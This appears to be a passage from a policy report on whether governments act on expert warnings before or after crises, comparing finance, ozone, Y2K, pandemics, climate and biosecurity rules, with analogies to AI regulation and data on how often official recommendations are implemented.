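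In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens after a crash and slackens as memories fade. His explanation, which is close to Olson's, is that investors and taxpayers are too scattered to organise unless a crisis has made them angry, while the industry stays organised. He therefore thinks reformers have to legislate during the crisis, even if the law is crude. Roberta Romano, another law professor, instead wants laws passed in a panic to expire unless Congress renews them. An expiry date would remove bad rules sooner, but on Coffee's account it would also give the industry a chance to block renewal when its opponents were no longer organised.

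Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds a similar cycle in ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Governments tended to loosen rules or subsidise credit during the boom and tighten rules after the bust, and the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Because Dagher picked notorious crises, the paper cannot show how often governments loosened the rules and nothing bad happened.

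The political scientist Daniel Drezner is much more positive. His paper *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012), which he expanded into the book *The System Worked* (2014), compares the crisis with the Great Depression. Four years after the 1929 crash, world trade was down about 25 per cent and industrial output about a third. Four years into the later crisis, trade was up more than 5 per cent and output about 10 per cent. Governments had also largely avoided a trade war. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the G20 and the Financial Stability Board are still central to financial coordination almost 20 years on.

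These readings conflict less than they seem to. Drezner mostly judges the emergency response, and the new safety rules contributed little to the recovery he measures, since banks only began to phase in Basel III in 2013. Coffee, Dagher, and McCarty and his co-authors judge whether governments made the next crisis less likely and kept it that way. Central banks could respond to the emergency by lending under powers they already had. Reducing the risk of another crisis required new laws and hundreds of rules, and most AI advice resembles that task more than emergency lending.

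### Testing the crisis hypothesis

One crisis, however large, cannot show that crises in general lead to reform. The crisis hypothesis in economics is the claim that crises cause reforms that would not otherwise have happened. It is hard to test, partly because of the circularity Rodrik objected to and partly because a country in terrible trouble usually improves somewhat whatever its government does.

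*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), by Allan Drazen and William Easterly, tested whether countries in the worst condition later did better than countries in only moderately bad condition. In an invented example, inflation falls from 1,000 per cent to 10 in one country and from 60 per cent to 30 in another. Ordinary recovery would explain why both rates fell, but not why the country that started with higher inflation ended with lower inflation. Drazen and Easterly found this pattern for extreme inflation and for very large gaps between official and black-market exchange rates, but not for budget deficits, foreign deficits or shrinking economies. Their test is indirect because they measured later economic results, not the reforms themselves.

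Inflation and banking crises also seem to differ. Inflation hurts almost everyone every month until the government acts, and that kind of pressure ends a war of attrition. In a banking crisis, emergency lending can stop most of the pain within months, before any reform. Bankers, borrowers and taxpayers also want different things, since each group can argue that somebody else should pay.

Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody compared financial policy in 35 countries from 1973 to 1996 in *Financial Reform* (2005). They defined reform as liberalisation, such as freeing interest rates or selling state banks. Crises in which a country ran short of foreign currency made reform more likely, while banking crises tended to set it back. This measure would count stricter banking rules after a crash as a step backwards, even if experts had recommended them. Whether such studies suggest that an AI disaster would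 lead to stricter rules therefore depends on whether they counted tightening or loosening as reform.

In a newer paper, *Financial Policymaking after Crises*, Orkun Saka, Yuemei Ji and Paul De Grauwe used data on 94 countries between 1973 and 2015. They found that financial crises often led governments to intervene more in finance, but only in democracies. Leaders barred by term limits from running again were considerably more likely to intervene, and some of their interventions favoured established banks. These findings support the view that disasters bring regulation, as well as Cochrane's suspicion about whom that regulation serves.

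Financial crises can also weaken the governments that would have to reform. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2014) combined surveys of voters' ideology with records of legislatures in a large group of countries. After a financial crisis, fewer people placed themselves in the political centre, governing coalitions shrank and oppositions grew. The paper concludes that the resulting stalemate makes major reform less likely. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis, enough to take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. Ordinary recessions did not have this effect.

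That is bad news for reformers, because strong governments appear to be best at using a crisis to pass reforms. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found in *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006) that countries were more likely to bring inflation and deficits under control during a crisis if a new government had just taken office with a large majority. The United States briefly had such a government in 2009, which may explain why it passed such a large law despite the polarisation.

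Mahmoud Mahmalat and Declan Curran reviewed the field in 2018, in a paper also called *Do Crises Induce Reform?*. They think the hypothesis is more widely believed than the evidence justifies. Studies disagree partly because they define both crisis and reform differently, and few measure whether the people in power saw the situation as a crisis. Gwern makes the same complaint about warning shots. The research as a whole supports the claim that some kinds of crisis, in some political conditions, make some kinds of reform more likely, which is a weaker claim than the one advisers often rely on.

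### What carries over to other fields

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the strength of the response to the 2008 crisis largely to institutions that already existed, a clear understanding of how the harm spread, and losses that hit all the major economies at once. The history of the derivatives rules partly supports each of these explanations.

The CFTC, the SEC and the Fed already had staff, inspectors and experience when Congress assigned them to write and enforce the new rules. They still took more than a decade to finish, so a government that had to build an AI regulator first would presumably take longer. An institute that needs developers' permission to test their models would start from a much weaker position than a bank supervisor, who can demand to see a bank's records.

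Understanding the immediate causes of the crisis helped officials mostly with the emergency response. They knew how one firm's failure frightened lenders to the next firm, and that was enough to decide on loans and guarantees. The deeper causes were still in dispute in 2011. After an AI disaster, officials might not know even the immediate cause if, as Leicht fears, nobody can quickly establish that AI was involved.

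Shared losses may be the hardest condition to reproduce. In 1998, one argument against Born was that business would move to London. After 2008, Britain had rescued its own banks and also wanted stricter rules, so American regulators had less reason to fear acting alone. Canada and Australia adopted Basel III even though none of their large banks had failed, so the losses did not have to be identical. But an AI accident confined to one country or company would leave its rivals with little reason to slow down and much to gain by continuing.

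## Why some long-warned risks were met in time and others were not

Brooksley Born's warning about derivatives changed nothing until the losses arrived, but governments acted sooner on some other dangers. People who think societies act in time usually cite the ozone layer and the millennium bug, and those who disagree cite pandemics and climate change. To compare the four fairly, we need the same facts about each: when somebody first gave a credible warning, when harm became visible, when governments first adopted a binding measure, what acting cost, who lost, and whether there was a substitute for whatever had to be given up.

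### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these gases are stable and do not burn. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. When the paper appeared, nobody had observed this happening.

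According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*, the industry roundly rejected the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, but the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed it in 1976. Starting in 1978, Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States banned CFC spray cans. The bans were clearly proactive, but they were also fairly easy because other propellants were cheap and many American shoppers had already given up CFC sprays. Refrigerators had no equally convenient substitute for CFCs, and world CFC production was growing again by the mid-1980s.

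The rest took about five years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate on ozone |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole |
| September 1986 | American CFC makers, including DuPont, the world's largest, accept the idea of international limits |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
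| November 1987 | A scientific conference confirms that chlorine chemicals are the main cause of the hole |
| March 1988 | DuPont refuses a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, then announces three weeks later that it will stop as substitutes become available |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to phase out CFCs altogether by 2000 |

The dates from November 1987 and March 1988 come from NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The treaty came before them, which is evidence against the views that governments waited for proof and that industry led the way.

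How far the Montreal Protocol was proactive depends on how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced it. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says leaders "sprang into action" after the discovery, but adds that they could only do so because the Vienna meeting had already cleared the way for negotiations. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* calls the Vienna Convention the first major global treaty to apply the precautionary principle. The precaution was modest, since the convention set no binding targets, as the journalist Sharmila Kuthunur notes. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that even the Montreal Protocol guarded against dangers that were still theoretical. But the hole had been in the news for two years when the protocol was agreed, and it very likely had some influence on the ministers who had to approve a 50 per cent cut.

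Most likely, theory was enough to bring about the spray-can bans and a promise to negotiate, the ozone hole helped bring about the first cuts, and confirmation of its cause led to the full phase-out. Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone. The ozone regime didn't either, but foresight played a far larger part here than it had before Chernobyl.

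### What changed DuPont's position

DuPont identified a leading replacement for its CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to manufacture it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It then did little with it, because the new chemical would cost more and no rule obliged anyone to buy it. As an example of industry resistance, *This Day in History* quotes a DuPont spokesman saying in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The objection was probably mainly to the United States acting alone, because an American rule would have handed customers to European producers, while an international one would not. DuPont accepted the idea of limits before it accepted that they were urgent, since it was still telling Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports.

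CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. As Dialogue Earth notes, the substitutes made political action easier because the case for it came to depend less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefit. The prospect of regulation also brought the substitutes to market, so their availability depended partly on what governments did.

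The Montreal Protocol's costs were small compared with its expected benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports US government estimates from the late 1980s that put the cost to the United States at about 21 billion dollars and the benefit at more than 3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. The estimated benefit was well over a trillion even if no other country joined, which made the choice unusually simple. The treaty also encouraged countries to join. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money.

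### The millennium bug

In 1971 the computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning about computers storing years as two digits. Very little happened for two decades, because computer memory was expensive and programmers assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article by Peter de Jager in the trade paper *Computerworld*, got more attention. In 1998 President Clinton set up a council to oversee repairs, and his budget office told federal agencies to finish by March 1999.

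The case is a poor example of long foresight because most organisations acted late, knowing exactly how long they could safely wait.

They also knew what to do. A programmer could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but slow, or use a shortcut called windowing, in which the program reads 00 to 29, say, as the 2000s and anything higher as the 1900s. Either way, the bank or power company that paid for the repair protected itself from the failure. The repairs didn't threaten any industry's business, and consultants could make a lot of money from them. In October 1998, Congress easily passed a law that helped by limiting companies' legal risk when they shared information about their date problems.

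The Y2K bug was real, even if the danger to society was smaller than people had feared. On New Year's Eve 1999, the United States could not process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. From January to May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Faults like the one in Sheffield were hard to notice, so a quiet New Year's Day does not establish how well the countries that did little to prepare fared.

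When the date was certain and nobody powerful objected, governments and companies were able to pay for an enormous repair to a problem that had not yet done much harm. Quiggin may still be right that much of the money was wasted, but that hardly matters for judging whether societies act before harm.

### Pandemic plans before 2020

Warnings about pandemics had neither advantage. *Emerging Infections* (1992), a US Institute of Medicine report, warned that new diseases would keep appearing and that the United States was complacent about them. After SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The revised rules oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain basic systems for detecting them. They are binding, but no country faced a penalty for ignoring them.

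In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of an influenza pandemic. The official report found that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 lessons. According to evidence before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had completed the work on 8 of them when Covid-19 arrived. Ministers had broadly endorsed the advice, but much of the work then stopped because the government moved staff to planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union, which had a fixed date.

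A smaller exercise that year, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that mattered more in 2020 than most of the influenza plan did. The government did not publish the report until 2021.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. The report warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy, and it criticized a cycle of panic and neglect. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later. No government could have done much with the report in that time, but most of its advice had been given before.

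Preparedness was also hard to measure. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world, but both went on to have high death rates from Covid-19. Officials who relied on that ranking would have seen little reason to hurry.

The inquiry's first report, which its chair Heather Hallett published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that nobody could stop influenza from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the deaths. The second report, in November 2025, judged the response "too little, too late" and cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how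 people would have behaved without the earlier lockdown, but few epidemiologists would dispute that it would have reduced deaths.

A traveller brought MERS to South Korea in 2015, and 38 people died. The government then gave itself powers to trace contacts and to approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it was testing people on a large scale within weeks. The reforms were a reaction to MERS, but they prepared the country for COVID-19. Britain had studied MERS in a simulation but had not had a comparable outbreak, and it changed much less.

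### What governments did after COVID-19

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, about three and a half years after member states agreed to negotiate one. No country can sign it yet because governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Signature and ratification have to wait for that annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

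Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries want firm contracts with the companies that use the data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, which would make it nearly impossible to hold a company to its obligations. This is the kind of dispute over who bears the burden that Alesina and Drazen described, and delay harms both sides only when the next pandemic comes.

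Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement. When a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They plan three more rounds between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). A few delegations told Ramakrishnan in September that they saw no reason to rush (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagrees, and told delegates in a speech, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic." The quotation comes from a source hostile to WHO, Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

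The American government says the United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, so the annex would not bind the country with the largest drug industry even if every other country agreed to it.

Funding has followed a similar course, and the cycle of panic and neglect seems to have taken about five years. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund that autumn, and donors had pledged roughly $3 billion in total by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had produced fastest against COVID-19.

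### American rules on risky biology

The United States has been more active on dangerous research. Soares treated the absence of a ban on gain-of-function work as proof that governments would not learn even from a pandemic, but the US government has since partly changed course.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that allowed risky pathogen research with closer review. The day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The replacement was issued on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition.

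The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or treatment, or recreating an extinct one. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and is supposed to answer within 90 days. Researchers who find that their work falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they may lose federal funding for up to five years.

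The policy does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and stopping all such research would need new legislation, according to its text. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, the Chinese news site Huxiu reports. Huxiu also reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Accidentally stopping tuberculosis research is a good example of what Cochrane and Thierer fear.

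This history fits neither the optimists' view nor the pessimists' very well. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the ban, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories were already in the Fink Report, a 2004 American expert study. The government took 22 years to act on the advice, although few people stood to lose and the cost was low. One likely reason is that the agencies that paid for the research also reviewed its risks. COVID-19 seems to have eventually helped bring about the policy, but this depended on the government being convinced that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. A later president could cancel the policy as quickly as Trump replaced the last one.

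A second rule is more clearly proactive. Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and careful suppliers check each customer and compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens. This screening was mostly voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the White House required federally funded researchers to buy only from approved suppliers that screen this way. The rule will take effect in stages over 340 days. It was a response to fear that AI could make pathogens easier to build, not to an attack with synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to security worries in both parties, some biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wanted screening written into law. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they lose business to any that don't.

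Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports American specialists' doubts about the new US rule on synthetic DNA. They say that it leaves out private customers and DNA-making machines already in laboratories, and that the standards institute that has to run the system is not assured of enough money. NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend the rules to private customers by using an existing text. Congress would then have adopted an off-the-shelf policy without a crisis.

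### Climate change and long problems

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In 2021 the UN's climate panel still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a narrower range.

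Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and rich countries accepted binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, though the United States never ratified it. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since Charney's report, and a lack of good science is not a reasonable explanation for this record.

In *Long Problems* (2024), the political scientist Thomas Hale gives three reasons why problems whose causes and effects lie more than a human lifetime apart are hard to govern. Action works best early, but that is when the harm is least visible and support is weakest. Many of the people with most at stake are not yet born and cannot vote or lobby. Institutions also lag, because governments design them for the problem as it looks at the time and then find them hard to change. Hale recommends, among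 other things, bodies that represent future generations, long-term targets, and rules that governments have to revisit.

Ozone is a partial exception to Hale's account. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s, yet governments acted. So a long delay between cause and effect makes early action harder but doesn't rule it out. Cutting carbon emissions also meant replacing the world's main source of energy, which had no affordable alternative in 1979. As solar power has become cheap, countries with little interest in climate policy have started to build a lot of it.

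### The four cases compared

| | Ozone | Millennium bug | Pandemics | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1971 | 1992, in *Emerging Infections* | 1979 |
| Visible harm | 1985, the ozone hole | Small faults before and after 1 January 2000 | 2003, SARS; 2020, COVID-19 | Gradual |
| First binding action | 1978, spray-can bans; 1987, treaty | 1998, deadlines for US agencies | 2005, revised health regulations | 1990, Finland's carbon tax; 1997, Kyoto |
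| Cost of acting | About 21 billion dollars for the US | About 100 billion dollars for the US | About 10.5 billion dollars a year in extra international funding | Trillions of dollars of investment a year |
| Who lost | A few chemical firms, which could sell the replacements | Hardly anyone; owners paid to protect their own systems | Taxpayers; under the new agreement, some drug companies | Coal, oil and gas producers, and heavy users of energy |
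| Substitute | For spray cans at once, for other uses within about a decade | Yes, corrected programs | No single one | Too expensive in 1979, now cheap for much electricity |

In both successes, a technical remedy was within reach, and the people who had to change could do so without losing their business. Cost alone does not distinguish the successes from the failures, since pandemic preparation is cheap. But that preparation must continue indefinitely, while a program needs its dates repaired only once. Early warning does not distinguish them either, since the longest wait in the table, 27 years, was for one of the successes.

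Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially four chosen because they are famous. If we assigned each case six yes-or-no features by coin toss, there would still be about a 32 per cent chance that at least one feature matched the successes and failures perfectly. A few more cases also do not fit the pattern. For example, leaded petrol poisoned refinery workers in 1924, and chemists knew of alternatives such as ethanol, yet the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

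Comparisons within a single case are more convincing because fewer other factors differ. The United States had the same scientific evidence about CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators, but banned only their use in spray cans, where they were easy to replace. This is better evidence than the contrast between ozone and climate that substitutes matter.

### Where AI stands on each point

Credible warnings about AI exist, but none rests on a mechanism that sceptics can test in a laboratory, as chemists could test Molina and Rowland's reaction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. Governments accepted such evidence about CFCs in 1978, but they had well-understood chemistry to build on, whereas the California report concedes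 that the science of evaluating AI is immature.

AI also has no fixed deadline, as the Y2K bug did on 1 January 2000. Some harm is already visible, including the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody can say when something much worse might follow, and a minister choosing between AI and a problem with a deadline will probably work on the one with the deadline. On the other hand, AI may not be a long problem in Hale's sense. If a dangerous model does damage within months of its release, the people who failed to act may still be in office, which gives them a motive that climate ministers in 1979 lacked. But if harm comes that quickly, institutions could also lag even further behind.

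AI policy proposals vary enormously in cost. Incident reports and DNA screening are cheap, but a halt to frontier training would cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars. CFCs were a small part of what DuPont sold, whereas frontier models are nearly the whole business of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a company can accept rules about how it makes its models but will fight hard against being stopped from making them.

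Whether a substitute exists may be the most open of these points. Customers who want more capability have no substitute for a more capable model, but few of them need help designing pathogens. If developers could remove that ability reliably and at little cost, the safer model would be a substitute, as hydrofluorocarbons were for CFCs. Research on how to remove it would make a later rule easier to pass. The technique would also have to withstand attempts to undo it, and it would do little about models whose weights are already public.

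Governments have less reason to act when the benefit depends on their rivals acting too. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and a country that requires AI incident reports may gain from them whatever others do. But a country that stops training frontier models gains much less if its rivals continue. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and an AI agreement could similarly withhold advanced chips from non-members. However, the Protocol's members were not relying on CFCs for military advantage, as countries may rely on AI.

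Governments could strengthen the ozone treaty after agreeing it. Their 1987 agreement to halve CFC production and use was too weak to let the ozone layer recover, but the treaty lets a large majority of members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change then binds all members without further ratification. An AI reporting law could likewise start with the largest developers and the worst incidents and expand later, using the updatable definitions that Winter and Bullock favour. Companies might oppose even a mild law because it could become stricter.

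## How often expert recommendations are adopted

Famous cases like the ozone layer are a poor guide to how governments usually treat expert advice. Several official bodies track what governments do with their recommendations, and researchers have run trials to see how officials respond to evidence. The adoption rates range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, partly because they measure different stages of adoption.

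### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

A 2018 US defence law created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to devise a strategy against cyberattacks before a crisis made one urgent. Its March 2020 report made 82 recommendations. gabsherm, who wants AI advisers to learn from the commission, writes that roughly 80 per cent were implemented over the following five years. Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) also reported that Congress and the executive branch had adopted 80 per cent.

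That figure includes unfinished work. A successor project, CSC 2.0, grades every recommendation once a year. Ma and Montgomery (2024), in *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, counted 39 as implemented and another 26 as "nearing implementation", which together make 79 per cent. The 26 were measures partly in force, or bills and orders with a clear path to approval. A year later, Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, reported the first large reversal:

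| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Delayed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

The share of the commission's recommendations that had been implemented fell from 48 to 35 per cent, mainly because the Trump administration cut staff and budgets. The State Department's cyber bureau, for example, still existed in law but had no confirmed head and was losing funding and staff, so the graders lowered its mark from full to partial. The federal cyber defence agency, CISA, lost nearly a third of its workforce. The director of national intelligence announced the closure of a threat-intelligence centre that the commission had wanted to strengthen.

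Ma and Montgomery count a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order, or somebody has taken "other definitive action", so their count mostly measures enactment. One of the 82 recommendations called for a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and Congress passed one in 2022. The law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident, much like the invented panel's duty for AI developers. The graders marked the recommendation as fully implemented, although in October 2025 Ma and Montgomery were still waiting for CISA to issue the final rule that would require companies to report.

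Grading the same list every year reveals some reforms that were not kept, which most counts miss. But the graders also campaign for the recommendations, and they are not always careful with the totals. The 2025 report puts more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, in the top two categories, but its own figures add up to 68 per cent. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the think tank that houses CSC 2.0, says three-quarters "have been implemented", while the 2025 report, published the same month, puts the figure at 35 per cent.

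### Why the commission did well

Even 35 per cent is respectable for a body that could only persuade. FDD cites a study by the political scientist Jordan Tama of 51 national security commissions. The government implemented about half of the recommendations from commissions that the executive branch set up after a crisis, and fully adopted about 31 per cent of those from commissions formed without one. This supports the view that a crisis helps, but not that governments ignore advice without one. The difference may exaggerate the effect of a crisis, because a president who appoints a commission with a narrow task probably wants to act on its advice.

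The Solarium Commission was not responding to a single crisis, but its membership gave it other advantages. Four of its 14 members sat in Congress, including Jim Langevin, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and Angus King, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. These committees write the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year, so the commission did not need Congress to find time for a separate bill. Four more members came from the executive branch, so agencies knew about the proposals before they were published.

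The commission's staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, an unusually large amount. They were also lucky in their timing. According to the commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, the pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, and congressional staff looking for material for the defence bill found the commission's drafts ready to use.

On 3 December 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) announced that the final text of that bill included 26 of its recommendations. The most important created a national cyber director in the White House. Many of the others were modest. Judging by their descriptions, 11 of the 26 ordered a report, review, study or assessment, four more ordered a plan or strategy, and one extended the commission's own term. *Implementing the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Recommendations*, in the Journal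 of Cyber Policy, had described the proposals going through Congress as inexpensive, "low-voltage, common sense ideas".

The SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered American government networks through a software company's updates, cannot explain the commission's first and largest batch of successes, though people sometimes credit it. The hack became public about ten days after that announcement. It mattered more for the incident-reporting law, which companies would have to pay to comply with. SC Media reported that lawmakers from both parties took up the idea in 2021 in response to SolarWinds, but a dispute over which organisations it should cover held it up in the Senate. The law needed a disaster and another year of argument to pass, whereas the cheap measures had passed before any disaster.

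### Auditors who follow up

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 1,833 recommendations in the 2025 fiscal year, far more than any commission makes. It usually addresses each one to a named agency. GAO staff then check what the agency did. They close a recommendation as implemented when its intent has been met, even if the agency chose a different method.

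GAO waits several years before calculating its main implementation rate, to give agencies time to act. Legis1, a site that follows congressional documents, reports that agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. The Defense Department's rate was 67 per cent. GAO's rate is a better measure of implementation than the Solarium grades, because an auditor looks for evidence that a change was made, not just promised. It is a weaker measure of whether changes last, because GAO generally stops tracking a recommendation after closing it.

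GAO designates some open recommendations as priorities that need attention from an agency's leaders, and agencies implement these much more slowly. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), the Treasury implemented four of its 34 in about a year. Legis1 reports that the Energy Department implemented five of 30. These figures are not directly comparable with the 77 per cent, because agencies had much less time and the lists exclude recommendations they had already implemented. Still, they suggest that an agency can have a good overall rate while leaving open the recommendations its auditors consider most important.

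Adoption also depends heavily on the type of request. GAO has made more than 4,000 recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010, and agencies have implemented about 84 per cent of them. The Solarium Commission, which advised the same government on the same subject, never had more than 48 per cent of its recommendations implemented. It often asked Congress to create or reorganise institutions, while an auditor such as GAO more often asks an agency to fix a fault in something it already runs.

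The size of a recommendation also affects whether it is carried out. From 2011 to March 2025, GAO made 2,049 recommendations to reduce overlap and duplication in government. Congress and agencies had fully addressed 71 per cent of them, according to Government Executive's *Government watchdog reports that its unimplemented recommendations could save $100 billion* (2025). GAO estimates that acting on those still open, along with 148 new ones, could save at least $100 billion.

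### British inquiries

For a long time Britain had no comparable count for its public inquiries, the investigations that ministers set up after disasters and scandals. In *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017), Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries since 1990. Ministers usually announce which of an inquiry's recommendations they accept, but the public often had no easy way to learn whether the government then carried them out.

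In *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024), a House of Lords committee found that governments too often accepted inquiries' recommendations and then failed to implement them, which made disasters more likely to recur. It wanted a permanent committee of both houses to monitor progress.

The government's response to the 2009 fire at Lakanal House in London, which killed six people, shows what can happen without such monitoring. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to review its building guidance, including the section on how fire spreads over outside walls. Ministers agreed but had not published new guidance by June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. Clearer guidance might not have prevented this, since the Grenfell inquiry found that manufacturers had misled the market about their products. But anyone counting accepted recommendations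 would have recorded the coroner's advice as a success for those four years. Much the same happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus.

In 2024 the Grenfell inquiry recommended that the government be legally required to keep a public record of such recommendations and what it has done about them. The government has since agreed to publish one for inquiry recommendations. The record will make broken promises easier to find, but someone in Parliament or the press will still have to check it.

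### The National Security Commission on AI

The law that created the Solarium Commission also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report in March 2021, the AI commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI.

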